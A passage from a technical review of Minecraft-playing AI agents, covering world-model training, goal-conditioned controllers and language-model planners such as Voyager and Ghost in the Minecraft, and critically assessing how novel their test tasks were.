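More recent benchmarks change the instructions or the rules. *CrafText Benchmark* (2025) gives agents written instructions and includes a test set with combinations of objects that did not occur in training. Two reward-trained agents scored 0.43 and 0.38 on this set, almost half below their training scores, though this drop was far smaller than in the pig test. Language models with no training on the task scored only 0.06 to 0.09, but the researchers did not tune the prompts. *Tape* (2026) tests agents in cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change by fixed rules. It changes these rules between training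 and testing, which in Minecraft would correspond to new recipes.

### Dreamer 4 and the road to diamonds

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that gets much further along the recipe graph. It plays from pixels with keyboard and mouse and crafts through the game's own menus. It learned to obtain diamonds without playing Minecraft during training, by practising inside a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action. The training data were 2,541 hours of recorded human play that OpenAI collected for VPT.

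The world model has two parts. A tokenizer compresses each video frame into a compact set of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts those numbers for the next frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. To train the dynamics model, Hafner and colleagues mix the true representation $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$:

$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\,z_1.$$

The network must recover $z_1$ from the mixture. When $\tau$ is close to 1, it only has to remove a little noise, but when $\tau$ is 0, it receives pure noise and must predict the next frame from the past and the actions alone. The model also learns to combine several small denoising steps into one large step, so it needs four passes per frame, while comparable models need 64 or more. This makes it fast enough to simulate Minecraft in real time on one graphics processor.

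The agent is then built on top of the world model in two further phases. In the first, the network receives a task label and learns by behaviour cloning to predict what the recorded players did next. It also learns to predict whether the task has just succeeded. In the second, the agent practises in imagination. The world model starts from a recorded moment and generates what would follow from the agent's own actions, and the network's success predictions supply the reward. Another part of the network estimates the value $v_t$ of future rewards. If an imagined attempt yields a return $R_t$, its advantage is

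$$A_t = R_t - v_t.$$

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while keeping the policy close to the cloned one. During real play, the policy chooses each action directly, without testing plans inside the world model.

A reward $k$ steps in the future counts for $0.997^k$ of its value. At twenty steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for about 3% of its value, and a reward twenty minutes away counts for practically nothing. When Dreamer 4 succeeds in reaching a diamond, it takes 20.7 minutes on average. The diamond reward therefore can't lead it to chop the first tree, so something else has to set the nearer goals.

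Hafner and colleagues supply those goals themselves. They trained the agent on 20 tasks:

- mining logs, cobblestone, coal, iron ore and diamonds;
- crafting planks, sticks, a crafting table, a furnace, iron ingots and three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron);
- placing and opening the crafting table and the furnace;
- using each of the three pickaxes.

For the diamond test, the researchers wrote a fixed sequence of 25 entries, each naming a task and an amount. It begins with ten logs and twenty planks, later includes three iron ore and eight cobblestone, and ends with mining diamonds. The policy handles some details, such as placing and fuelling the furnace, but the researchers worked out the order and the amounts.

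Their results give an idea of how much the task labels and the sequence contribute. They tested a cloned version of the agent with and without task labels, before any practice in imagination. The figures below are success rates over 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting with an empty inventory.

| Item | Cloned, no task labels | Cloned, with labels and sequence | Full Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
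| Wooden pickaxe | 77.3% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
| Stone pickaxe | 38.4% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 1.2% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.1% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Adding the labels and sequence raised the cloned agent's success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.1% to 16.9%. Training in imagination then raised it to 29.0% and produced the only diamonds, which the agent obtained in seven episodes. The labels were present in both training and testing, so part of the first gain may come from clearer training rather than from the order of subtasks at test time. Still, the agent without labels seldom got past stone tools, although it had learned from recordings of people who did.

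Hafner and colleagues tested no target outside the 20 training tasks. The agent had trained to mine or craft all twelve items they used to measure progress. No one could have asked this version for a compass, because it receives its task as one of 20 switches, and none stands for a compass or for redstone. The researchers note that written task descriptions could easily replace the switches. That would make the request possible, but the pig test is a reason to doubt that the policy could carry it out. Someone would also have to add redstone to the sequence.

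The world model covers much more than the 20 tasks. A person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, including building a wall, riding a boat and entering a portal, and succeeded at 14, compared with five in the best earlier model. The person supplied the goals and plans, so the result shows only that the model can predict the consequences of many actions that its policy was never trained to take.

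Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on video of the Nether and the End, two regions that look quite unlike the ordinary world, without any of the keyboard and mouse actions. On two measures of image accuracy, the model still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that full action data would have brought.

A planner could in principle use such a model to try out ways to obtain a new item. This would be difficult for a compass with the current model, because it retains only 9.6 seconds of play and the items in its imagined inventory sometimes change. Hafner and colleagues list longer memory, language understanding and automatic discovery of subgoals as future work.

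## Agents trained on recorded play: new instructions and demonstrations

A recording of someone playing Minecraft shows which buttons the player pressed but seldom what the player was trying to do. To train a controller that accepts a goal, researchers usually label frames with what the player does later in the recording, a method called hindsight relabelling. If the player chops a tree, for example, they label the frames from the preceding few seconds with the goal of chopping that tree. A network that learns to choose actions from both the frames and the goal is called a goal-conditioned policy, written $\pi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g)$.

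The goal $g$ can be a sentence, a short video or an object marked in an image. Most of these controllers reuse VPT's recordings, its network or both. In each case, the goal describes something that happened soon afterwards in the training recordings, whereas crafting a compass takes many minutes of play.

### A goal in words: STEVE-1

Lifshitz and colleagues introduced STEVE-1 in 2023. According to *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they trained it in two stages. They first fine-tuned VPT to reach a goal given as MineCLIP's vector for 16 frames from later in the same recording. They then trained another network on about 10,000 pairs of text and video to turn a sentence into the vector that a matching clip would have.

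A new sentence can therefore work if the second network places it near a vector that the controller has already learned to follow. "Unseen" here mostly means unseen wording. If the recordings contain little of the activity itself, the controller won't have learned how to do it, even if the sentence is translated correctly. Similarly, in the pig-hunting test, the reward model handled the new command better than the policy did.

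A clip of less than a second also shows an outcome without the steps that led to it. A picture of a finished house, for example, doesn't show how it was built. In tests by Cai and colleagues, STEVE-1 did well at running and at collecting grass and wood, but struggled to build a snow golem, a creature that comes to life when a player stacks two snow blocks and a carved pumpkin.

STEVE-1's behaviour varies even on simple commands. In *MoEC*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave it the same instruction in similar settings. It collected 2 to 7 seeds in one test and 8 to 13 blocks of dirt in another. An agent following a plan that depends on a fixed number of items would need to check its inventory after each step.

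### A goal shown on video: GROOT

GROOT takes its goal from a reference video of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. It learned from the VPT recordings that Dreamer 4 also used. During training, an encoder watches a whole segment of play and compresses it into a goal vector. The policy sees only the frames so far, together with this vector, and has to predict what the player did next. In simplified form, training minimizes

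$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, g) + 0.01\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(g \mid o_{1:T}) \,\|\, p(g \mid o_{1:t})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is behaviour cloning. In the second, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over goals given the whole segment, and $p$ is the distribution predicted from only the frames so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two differ.

When a player with an axe faces a tree, the frames so far are compatible with either chopping it or walking past, so the goal vector has to convey which one the player does. The second term discourages the vector from also conveying unnecessary details, such as the shape of the tree. With this term, GROOT collected about twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood as without it. The term made no significant difference to shooting a bow, which depends little on the terrain.

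To test GROOT, the researchers gave it a recording of a person doing each task as its goal and placed it in a different biome (a type of terrain such as forest or plains). The suite has 30 tasks, including five craft tasks and five build tasks, and nearly all of these ten supply the materials beforehand. The table shows four for which the researchers measured success automatically.

| Task | Supplied beforehand | What counts as success | GROOT's success |
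|---|---|---|---|
| Smelt food | Furnace, mutton, coal | Placing the furnace and loading it with mutton and coal | Close to human players' 100% |
| Enchant a sword | Enchanting table, three diamond swords, lapis lazuli | Placing the table, loading it and choosing an enchantment | Close to human players' 100% |
| Build a snow golem | Snow blocks, carved pumpkins | Stacking the blocks in the right order | 60% |
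| Make obsidian | Two buckets of water, two of lava | Pouring both so that they fuse | 50% |

The supplied items let GROOT skip most of the recipe graph. A player who starts with nothing has to find diamonds to make a diamond sword, or smelt iron to make a bucket. GROOT only had to carry out the last few actions, which the reference video demonstrated. It failed on the snow golem and obsidian largely because it could not reliably recognize which item was in which slot of the bar at the bottom of the screen, so it often did not switch to the right one.

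The other craft tasks are similar. GROOT starts with a stack of planks for the crafting table task, and with stone and a stonecutter for the stone-cutting task. The ladder task lists a crafting table and planks as supplies, but ladders require sticks, so an agent would first have to make sticks, a step the grading scale leaves out.

People also chose the better attempt in each of 1,500 pairs of clips from across the whole suite. GROOT's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, was 150 points higher than STEVE-1's, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. GROOT had a large lead on the build and tool tasks, but the version of STEVE-1 that takes a short clip as its goal did better on the craft tasks, especially at making a crafting table. Cai and colleagues attribute this to crafting being so common in the recordings that a glimpse of the outcome is enough to trigger the right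 actions.

The reference video doesn't always control GROOT's behaviour. On tasks such as making obsidian, the agent tended to wander around, as the recorded players often did. The researchers reduced this tendency by running the network twice at each step, once with the real goal and once with a video of someone roaming freely. Each run gives every possible action a score $f$, and they combined the scores as

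$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o_{1:t}, g_{\text{goal}}) - \lambda\, f(o_{1:t}, g_{\text{roam}}).$$

Suppose that, with the obsidian video as the goal, walking forward scores 3 and pouring lava scores 2, so the agent tends to walk. With the roaming video, walking scores 3 and pouring scores 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the value the researchers used, the combined score is 3 for walking and 3.5 for pouring, so the agent now tends to pour lava. The correction raises the scores of actions that the goal makes more likely than usual. STEVE-1 uses the same method with a larger $\lambda$ of about 6.5, possibly because the network it started from had learned to play without any goal.

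Cai and colleagues also tried to make GROOT follow text. They took labels such as "mine block oak log" from the game's event log and trained a text encoder on the matching clips. In 30-second episodes, the average number of logs rose from 0.4 to 3.7, and stone from 1.8 to 11.5. Seagrass, which had only about 300 examples, went from 1.3 to 1.2. They call this work preliminary and do not expect the text version to generalize much to new instructions.

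### A goal marked in view: ROCKET-2 and reinforcement learning

ROCKET-2 receives an image of the scene from another camera position, with the target object marked, and a type of interaction, such as breaking or using the object. It has to work out where the object is relative to its own view. If the object is behind a hill, the agent can still find its way using landmarks that appear in both images. The training examples come from recorded play in which the target stays the same throughout a sequence, so any frame that shows the target can serve as the goal image. The network also learns to predict whether the target is visible and where its centre lies on the screen.

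This goal identifies a particular object, such as the sheep on the left, which a sentence often fails to do. But the object must already exist, so a tester could mark a block of redstone ore for ROCKET-2 to mine but not a compass that nobody has crafted yet.

ROCKET-2's imitation training left it weak when the two camera views differed greatly. In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained it further by trial and error on about 100,000 automatically generated tasks. In each task, the agent must approach, break, use or hunt a target, and it earns a reward only if it succeeds. A program picks the world, starting point, target and camera view. Training also penalizes the agent for straying too far from the original ROCKET-2's behavior, and without this penalty its performance eventually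 collapsed.

Further training after imitation raised the average success rate from 7% to 28%. In archery, the rate rose from under 1% to 28%, so further training can bring out a skill that imitation alone rarely produced. In a separate comparison, the trained agent succeeded in 48% of tasks whose target was out of sight at the start, while most earlier agents succeeded only at easier kinds of task.

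STEVE-1 stayed near zero when Cai and colleagues trained it by the same method. They conclude that language gives too little guidance about distant or hidden targets. However, the two agents received different amounts of information, because a marked image shows which sheep to shoot and what surrounds it, while a command to shoot a sheep gives neither detail. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents with text goals learn less well from rewards.

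The researchers then tested the trained agent, without any more training, in two other simulators and on a small robot car. They wrote rules to translate Minecraft's controls into those of each new environment. In the car's harder test, a cardboard box hid a yellow ball, and the goal image showed the scene from above. The original ROCKET-2 reached the ball in 3 of 12 attempts and the further-trained version in 8 of 12, though with so few attempts some of the gap could be luck.

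The car often failed over longer distances and sometimes hit obstacles. Its camera sat much closer to the floor than a Minecraft player's eyes, so floors and blank walls filled much of the image. In a simulated rescue task, the agent failed to open doors. The translated controls left out the button that opens doors in Minecraft, so this failure is not evidence about what the agent learned. The researchers attribute it to Minecraft lacking this skill, but Minecraft does have doors.

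Each of these tasks supplies the equipment the agent needs, such as a bow and 64 arrows for archery. The agent's ability to find and reach a marked object transfers to the new environments. That ability would help with mining redstone, but the agent would still have to be told that it needed redstone. After this training, the agent also rarely used skills that had not been rewarded, such as blocking monsters with a shield or climbing by placing blocks beneath itself, although the original network may have learned both from recordings.

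### Wider tests in 2025 and 2026

Agents that do well on a few familiar tasks can do badly on a wider selection. In *OpenHA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) designed and checked a suite of more than 800 tasks by hand. They ran each agent at least three times on every task. The table shows average success rates.

| Agent | Moving and gathering | Crafting and other menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
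| VPT | 6.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| ROCKET-1 (an earlier agent that marks objects) | 18.9% | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| JARVIS-VLA (a vision-language model that controls the game directly) | 30.0% | 25.1% | 18.5% |
| Pointing model with a separate controller | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

The form of the goal strongly affects which tasks an agent can complete. ROCKET-1, which needs an object to mark in the scene, failed every menu task. An agent that issued only movement commands such as "go forward, turn left" killed sheep almost every time but also failed every menu task, because its commands could not specify an item.

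OpenHA is a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on VPT's recordings. It can first write an intermediate step, such as approaching a tree at certain screen coordinates, and then the keys and mouse movements that carry it out. If $A$ is the intermediate step and $a$ the final action, the model learns

$$P(A, a \mid \text{instruction}, \text{image}) = P(A \mid \text{instruction}, \text{image}) \; P(a \mid \text{instruction}, \text{image}, A).$$

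Training on several kinds of intermediate step seems to have helped OpenHA even when it wrote none of them. Without writing any, it succeeded in 31.9% of combat tasks, compared with 10.0% for a similar model trained only on keyboard and mouse actions. Smaller differences in the paper deserve less weight because it reports both 30.1% and 27.5% for OpenHA's success at moving and gathering without intermediate steps, and it lists some identical scores for different models.

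The tasks in the suite are also short. No agent averaged more than 398 steps in any category, or about 20 seconds of play at the game's usual rate. That is enough time to use a crafting table but hardly enough to gather materials for a compass.

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the controller itself. MoEC keeps STEVE-1's network fixed and adds small output layers, which they call experts, for situations in which STEVE-1 fails. GPT-4o serves as the planner and also diagnoses failures. The controller works as follows:

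1. The planner issues a subgoal, and the controller looks for experts stored under exactly that subgoal.
2. Among these, it chooses the one whose stored scene best matches the latest 16 frames, with a penalty for experts whose results vary widely.
3. If no expert matches well enough, STEVE-1 acts with its original output layer.
4. After a failure, GPT-4o judges whether the plan or the control was at fault. If it was the control and the scene is new enough, a new expert trains by reinforcement learning from the point of failure.

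Wu and colleagues tested MoEC on more than 70 tasks that start with an empty inventory. On average, MoEC succeeded in 46.3% of attempts at items in the iron group, compared with 34.6% for JARVIS-1, an earlier agent with a planner and one general controller. For diamond items, MoEC succeeded in 10.0% of attempts and JARVIS-1 in 9.0%. Optimus-1, another planner-based agent, did about as well as MoEC, with 48.3% for iron items and 11.6% for diamond items.

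Removing the experts tests their contribution more cleanly. Success fell from 57.8% to 32.8% for shears and from 8.8% to 6.7% for a diamond pickaxe. It hardly changed for a wooden bowl, which needs only a short chain of steps.

Separate experts also avoid the loss of skill that can occur when one network is trained on several tasks in turn. When the researchers trained STEVE-1 in turn on collecting seeds, dirt, flowers and logs, the average amount of dirt it collected fell from 12.2 to 7.8. With separate experts, it rose to 15.4. But the exact match in step 1 limits how much the experts help with new tasks. An expert trained to mine iron isn't used when the planner's instruction is to mine redstone, although the movements are nearly the same.

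### What the tests kept out of training

"Unseen" covers very different things in these studies, and most of them changed the world while leaving the tasks familiar.

| Agent and test | What was new | Tasks held out of training |
|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 and GROOT on the 30-task suite | Biome, and perhaps some rare activities | None deliberately |
| ROCKET-2 after further training, in Minecraft | World, starting point and camera view | No type of interaction |
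| The same agent in other simulators and on the car | The whole environment | The environments, though the goal was still to reach or use a marked object |
| OpenHA on its suite | World seed and starting point | None claimed |
| MoEC on crafting targets | Little, after practice on failed episodes | None |

Cai and colleagues say that some build tasks are rare or even absent in the recordings. However, they trained GROOT on all the available recordings, without holding out snow golems or obsidian to test whether the agent could still make them. GROOT's 60% on snow golems may therefore be generalization to a new structure or imitation of a few examples.

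Wang and colleagues describe their test environments as out-of-distribution, but the environments are new only in their world seeds and starting points, which is the mildest kind of novelty. In MoEC, new experts practise on a failed episode, and the researchers then reset the world and run that episode again. They exclude the practice from the scores, but the agent has still practised the kind of situation on which they test it.

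Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) faced a more severe change. It combines a Gemini language model with training on play in video games, and DeepMind tested it on Minecraft, which was not among those games. Minecraft's controls, scenery and goals were all new to its game training, but the language model could still draw on recalled knowledge of Minecraft. Holding out a whole game also differs from holding out one item, because an agent could succeed with a basic skill that many games share, such as walking up to a tree.

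### Short skills and distant items

A plausible reading of these results is that controllers trained on recorded play can recombine short skills but cannot put them in the order needed to make a new item that takes many steps. The evidence that they can recombine skills is fairly direct. Cai and colleagues joined a clip of someone chopping trees to a clip of someone hunting animals and gave GROOT the result as a single goal. The agent collected wood in a forest and killed animals on a plain, at about 60% of the rate it achieved with a clip of one activity. MoEC also reuses skills across targets. Its success rate for shears rose from 32.8% to 57.8% once the controller had experts for the stone stage of the crafting chain, and adding experts for iron did not raise it further.

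Neither controller had to work out an order. GROOT could respond to whichever target was nearby, and MoEC received its sequence from GPT-4o. Building a snow golem does require the right order, but the reference video shows it.

GROOT's longest test makes this division of labour especially clear, because the researchers decided how deep to dig and when to turn. They gave the agent a diamond pickaxe and a video of someone digging down. Once it dropped below layer 12, where diamonds are common, a rule replaced the video with one of someone mining horizontally. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts and STEVE-1 in none. If the two agents were equally good, all four successes would go to the same agent about 11% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that GROOT is better. The recordings add some support, because STEVE-1 kept descending until it got stuck in unbreakable rock, while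 GROOT held its depth.

These networks can learn some long sequences, so the second half of the reading goes too far if it means they learn none. Even without task labels, the cloned version of Dreamer 4 often made a stone pickaxe, so imitation can teach the common opening moves. A version of VPT with further reward training can obtain diamonds starting from an empty inventory. However, Cai and colleagues report that it looks for trees first wherever they place it and has lost most skills outside the route to diamonds. This version takes no goal as input, so it could not switch to making a compass on request even if it had the skills. Its behaviour closely fits the earlier description of a memorized routine.

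A stronger test would give GROOT an empty inventory and a video of someone crafting a compass. The video would show a few seconds of mouse movements in a menu, with no trees, ore or furnace. GROOT would probably open its own inventory or start wandering, because its training never required a goal vector to represent events many minutes away. Neither GROOT nor ROCKET-2 faced such a test in these studies, so the claim that they cannot order skills to make a new item rests on how they work and on the help researchers gave them.

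MoEC's failures suggest that when a separate model plans the order of steps, planning becomes the main source of failure as execution improves. Wu and colleagues sampled 50 failures from each of three stages of MoEC's training. Early on, GPT-4o attributed at least 65% of them to the controller, but in the last stage it attributed at least 90% to the plan. These shares are rough because GPT-4o also wrote the plans.

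## Language-model planners: crafting items they have not crafted before

MoEC's planner had to work through a controller that often failed, so its results reflect keyboard and mouse control as much as planning. Voyager acts through Mineflayer's code interface, so its results are closer to a test of planning alone. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, first let the agent explore and fill its skill library, then asked it for a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass.

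During exploration, GPT-4 proposes each new task based on the agent's inventory, surroundings and record of successes and failures. If four rounds of code fail, Voyager moves on to another task. No network parameters change, so anything the agent learns that could help with a later target is stored in the library as human-readable code.

### A compass, traced through Voyager

Given an empty inventory and the goal of crafting a compass, Voyager works as follows:

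1. GPT-4 breaks the goal into subgoals, such as mining logs and smelting iron.
2. For the current subgoal, the smaller model GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion. Voyager combines this with feedback from the game, turns the text into a vector and retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions have the most similar vectors.
3. GPT-4 receives those programs, some basic commands for mining, crafting and smelting, and the agent's current state. It writes a plan and then a JavaScript function.
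4. Mineflayer runs the function and returns any errors, along with messages such as "I cannot make stone_shovel because I need: 2 more stick".
5. A separate GPT-4 prompt acts as a critic. It reads the inventory and decides whether the agent has completed the subgoal. If not, it suggests a correction, and GPT-4 rewrites the function.

The messages in step 4 reveal part of the recipe graph. If GPT-4 tried to craft a compass without the ingredients, such a message would list the missing iron ingots and redstone. GPT-4 could then work backwards from the compass even if it could not recall the recipe.

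The stored programs can also do some of the working backwards. Wang and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to write functions that check for the items they need and collect any that are missing. In one example from their prompts, a program for mining cobblestone checks the inventory for a wooden pickaxe and, if there is none, calls another program to craft one. A chain of such programs searches backward as it runs and skips crafting the pickaxe when the agent already has one, which is the behaviour the starting-inventory test checks for.

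Other programs in the library are closer to memorized routines. The one for smelting five pieces of raw iron makes a furnace if necessary, but it never checks that the agent has iron or coal. The one for mining deepslate, a hard rock found deep underground, assumes that the agent has an iron pickaxe. The one for making planks has a bug. If the inventory has no logs, it mines one but then uses the result of its earlier, empty search, so it tries to craft an item with no name. These programs presumably entered the library because the agent happened to have the right materials when it first ran them. In a new world with an empty inventory, GPT-4 has to supply the missing steps.

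### The test on four targets

Wang and colleagues cleared the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it three attempts at each item. An attempt failed if the agent had not obtained the item after 50 prompts, where a prompt is one round of writing and running code. They also tested Voyager without its library, and three general methods for language-model agents (AutoGPT, ReAct and Reflexion), which they adapted to Minecraft. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of prompts in brackets.

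| System | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 of 3 (19) | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (18) | 12 of 12 |
| Voyager without its library | 2 of 3 (36) | 3 of 3 (30) | 3 of 3 (27) | 3 of 3 (26) | 11 of 12 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 1 of 3 (39) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 (30) | 4 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
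| ReAct | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Reflexion | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 12 |

The library made Voyager faster, but most of its ability to reach a new target was there without it. The two versions had one failure between them in 24 attempts, and if the library made no difference to success, that failure would still fall on the version without it half the time. The saving in prompts is better established because it appears for all four items, from 22% for the lava bucket to 47% for the diamond pickaxe. (The Gemini agents that later defeated the Ender Dragon started with no library at all.)

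GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft can't be the whole explanation either, because AutoGPT also used GPT-4. AutoGPT broke the goal into subgoals and received the same messages and errors, but it had no critic. It treated a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, so a program that searched for iron and found none could count as a success. Reflexion had Voyager's critic but did not break the goal down. Voyager without its library had the critic and broke the goal down, and it succeeded 11 times. This suggests that a planner needs to both divide the goal and check each part, although the systems also differed in other ways.

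In the exploration phase, Voyager also found 73% fewer different items when Wang and colleagues removed the critic. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5.

The limit of 50 prompts may make the other systems look weaker than they are. When AutoGPT explored freely, it took an average of 92 prompts to make its first wooden tool, but it made iron tools in all three runs, after an average of 135 prompts. Its goal there was to collect as many items as possible, which is less direct than a request for a compass. Even so, AutoGPT may have failed to craft any of the four test items partly because it is slow.

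Three attempts per item leave a lot of uncertainty. The lowest success rate $p$ that is compatible with three successes out of three, by the usual 95% standard, satisfies

$$p^3 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.29.$$

Voyager might therefore fail to make a compass in most attempts and still have produced this result. Pooling all 12 attempts raises the lower limit to about 74% for the full system and about 62% for the version without the library. Pooling assumes that the four items are equally difficult and the attempts independent, which is doubtful if they all relied on the same library.

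Unlike a human player, Voyager came back to life nearby with its inventory intact whenever it died, so a fall into lava set it back little. The earlier formula for chain length assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, so it would badly underestimate such an agent.

### How new the four items were

Wang and colleagues list everything that Voyager obtained in three exploration runs, and none of the four targets appears. The targets are also absent from a developer's partial list of several dozen programs from the released library, in *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026). However, the icon key for Wang and colleagues' exploration chart includes a compass, a golden sword and a lava bucket, so a run outside the three lists may have obtained them.

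Even if all four items were new, some were very close to what the agent had practised. How close depends on which run produced the library used in the test, and Wang and colleagues don't say which run that was.

| Target | Closest items from the first two runs | Closest items from the third run |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Iron pickaxe, diamond sword |
| Golden sword | Iron sword | Gold ingot, diamond sword |
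| Lava bucket | Water bucket | Iron ingot |
| Compass | Iron ingot | Clock |

A clock is crafted from four gold ingots around one pile of redstone dust, so an agent with the third run's library had already completed every step of the compass chain, but with gold instead of iron. In the other two runs, the agent never obtained redstone, so the compass required a step it had not practised. After those runs, the lava bucket was the easy target, because the library had a program for filling a bucket with water.

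GPT-4's training data almost certainly included the recipes for all four items, so the items were new only to the library. Success therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 searched for a plan or recalled one. Starting every attempt with an empty inventory does little to distinguish the two.

A person can also contribute to the plan. MineDojo, the project that published Voyager's code, warns in the instructions that GPT-4's subgoals are occasionally illogical and tells users to regenerate them if they notice a flaw. A success rate from runs where users do this would overstate what the agent can do alone.

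### Ghost in the Minecraft and the 262 items

*Ghost in the Minecraft* describes an agent from the same year that obtained all 262 items on its researchers' list for the Overworld, the ordinary world where players start. The list leaves out anything that requires trading with villagers, opening treasure chests, finding special structures or using one particular enchantment. Among earlier agents, by the same researchers' count, DEPS had obtained 69 items, VPT 15 and DreamerV3 13.

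The agent plans using an explicit version of the backward search described earlier. GPT-3.5 reads the recipe and wiki text for a target and fills in a form with the target's prerequisites. The system repeats this for each prerequisite, producing a tree of subgoals that the agent works through from the bottom up.

Little of this depends on GPT-3.5's knowledge of Minecraft. The recipes come from data in the game simulator, and the wiki text adds tips, such as the depth at which diamonds are common. The language model mostly copies facts into the form, and the means-end reasoning comes from the repeated decomposition. But the decomposition doesn't use the agent's inventory. If the agent started with an iron pickaxe, the tree would still include making one, and a later stage with access to the inventory would have to skip that step.

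That later stage, also GPT-3.5, turns each subgoal into a sequence of actions such as exploring, approaching, mining, digging down and crafting. The researchers had a language model break down 3,141 Minecraft tasks to find the most useful actions, then wrote the code for each by hand. Underground, for example, the exploring action digs a tunnel one block wide and two high until the target comes into view. The agent senses its surroundings through simulated laser rays and a map of nearby blocks, and does not use the screen image. The researchers also set it to break blocks much faster than a normal player.

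None of the 262 items was truly held out. Before the test, the researchers broke every item down into a tree of subgoals and had the agent practise each subgoal with the necessary materials and tools already supplied. Practice on a subgoal ended after five successes, which GPT-3.5 summarized into a reference plan. The agent had therefore already practised every step in making a compass, including crafting the compass itself. The test additionally required it to combine these steps, starting from an empty inventory.

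The researchers measured how much each part of the system helps an agent obtain a diamond. They ran 40 ten-minute games for each row below.

| Parts of the system | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Action planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| Plus breaking the goal into subgoals | 2.5% | 0% |
| Plus feedback after each action | 20% | 5% |
| Plus recipes and wiki text | 57.5% | 35% |
| Plus reference plans from practice | 95% | 67.5% |

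For diamonds, practice added about as much as the recipes and wiki text did. An agent asked to craft a held-out item would have no reference plan for at least the last step, but it could use its plans for the familiar earlier steps. Its success rate would probably fall between those in the last two rows.

An item also counts toward the 262 if the agent obtained it just once. The researchers ran 20 games for each item, and up to 200 if the agent succeeded at most once. Its success rate was 100% for simple wooden tools, 4% for an enchanting table and 0.5% for rabbit stew, which is one success in 200 games. The rate was 60% for a compass and 25% for a clock. The two recipes have the same shape, but a clock takes four gold ingots instead of four iron ones, and gold is harder to find.

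The comparison with DEPS is more informative than the one with VPT and DreamerV3, which does not test generalization because neither agent takes a request. In DEPS ("describe, explain, plan and select"), a language model revises its plan after failures and a trained controller carries it out. According to *Ghost in the Minecraft*, the controller limits DEPS, since no plan for lapis lazuli, a blue mineral, can succeed if the controller never learned to mine it. DEPS made an iron pickaxe in 10% of attempts and obtained a diamond in 0.6%, but a rival group reported these figures.

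The four items from Voyager's test are also on the list of 262. *Ghost in the Minecraft* reports success rates of 50% for the diamond pickaxe and the lava bucket, 45% for the golden sword and 60% for the compass. Voyager succeeded in all three attempts at each item. An agent with these rates could easily do that for any one item, but it would succeed in all twelve attempts only about three times in 10,000. Voyager was therefore probably more reliable in its own setting, where death carried little penalty and Mineflayer could report ore hidden behind rock.

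### Supplied, recalled and learned recipes

A planner can get a recipe from its designers, from its language model's memory or from trial and error in the game. The source determines how the planner would handle an item that no text describes or a familiar item whose recipe has changed.

| Source of the recipe | Example | If a tester changed the compass recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | *Ghost in the Minecraft* | The agent would need the new recipe in its database |
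| Recalled | Voyager | GPT-4's first plan would fail, but the crafting messages could correct it |
| Learned by trial | DECKARD, XENON | The agent could discover the change through failed and successful attempts |

The recipes a language model recalls are often wrong. During exploration, GPT-4 proposed that Voyager make copper swords and copper chestplates, which did not exist in the game, and it repeatedly tried to use cobblestone as furnace fuel. A planner must therefore be able to recognize targets that cannot be made. *Plancraft*, a 2024 benchmark, tests this by including deliberately impossible crafting tasks. Voyager has no way to label a proposed task impossible, so it abandons the copper sword after four rounds, just as it would abandon a possible item that it had failed to make.

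In *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023) asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to give the recipes and required tools for 391 Minecraft items. Codex named the right ingredients for 66% of the items, and both the right ingredients and the right amounts for 55%. For the 37 items in the main tool progression, these figures were 81% and 69%.

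Their agent, DECKARD, treats these answers as guesses to check. Let $G$ be the guessed recipe graph and $V$ the set of items that the agent has actually obtained. Before each attempt, the agent finds its frontier,

$$F = \{x \in V : (x, y) \in G \text{ for some } y \notin V\},$$

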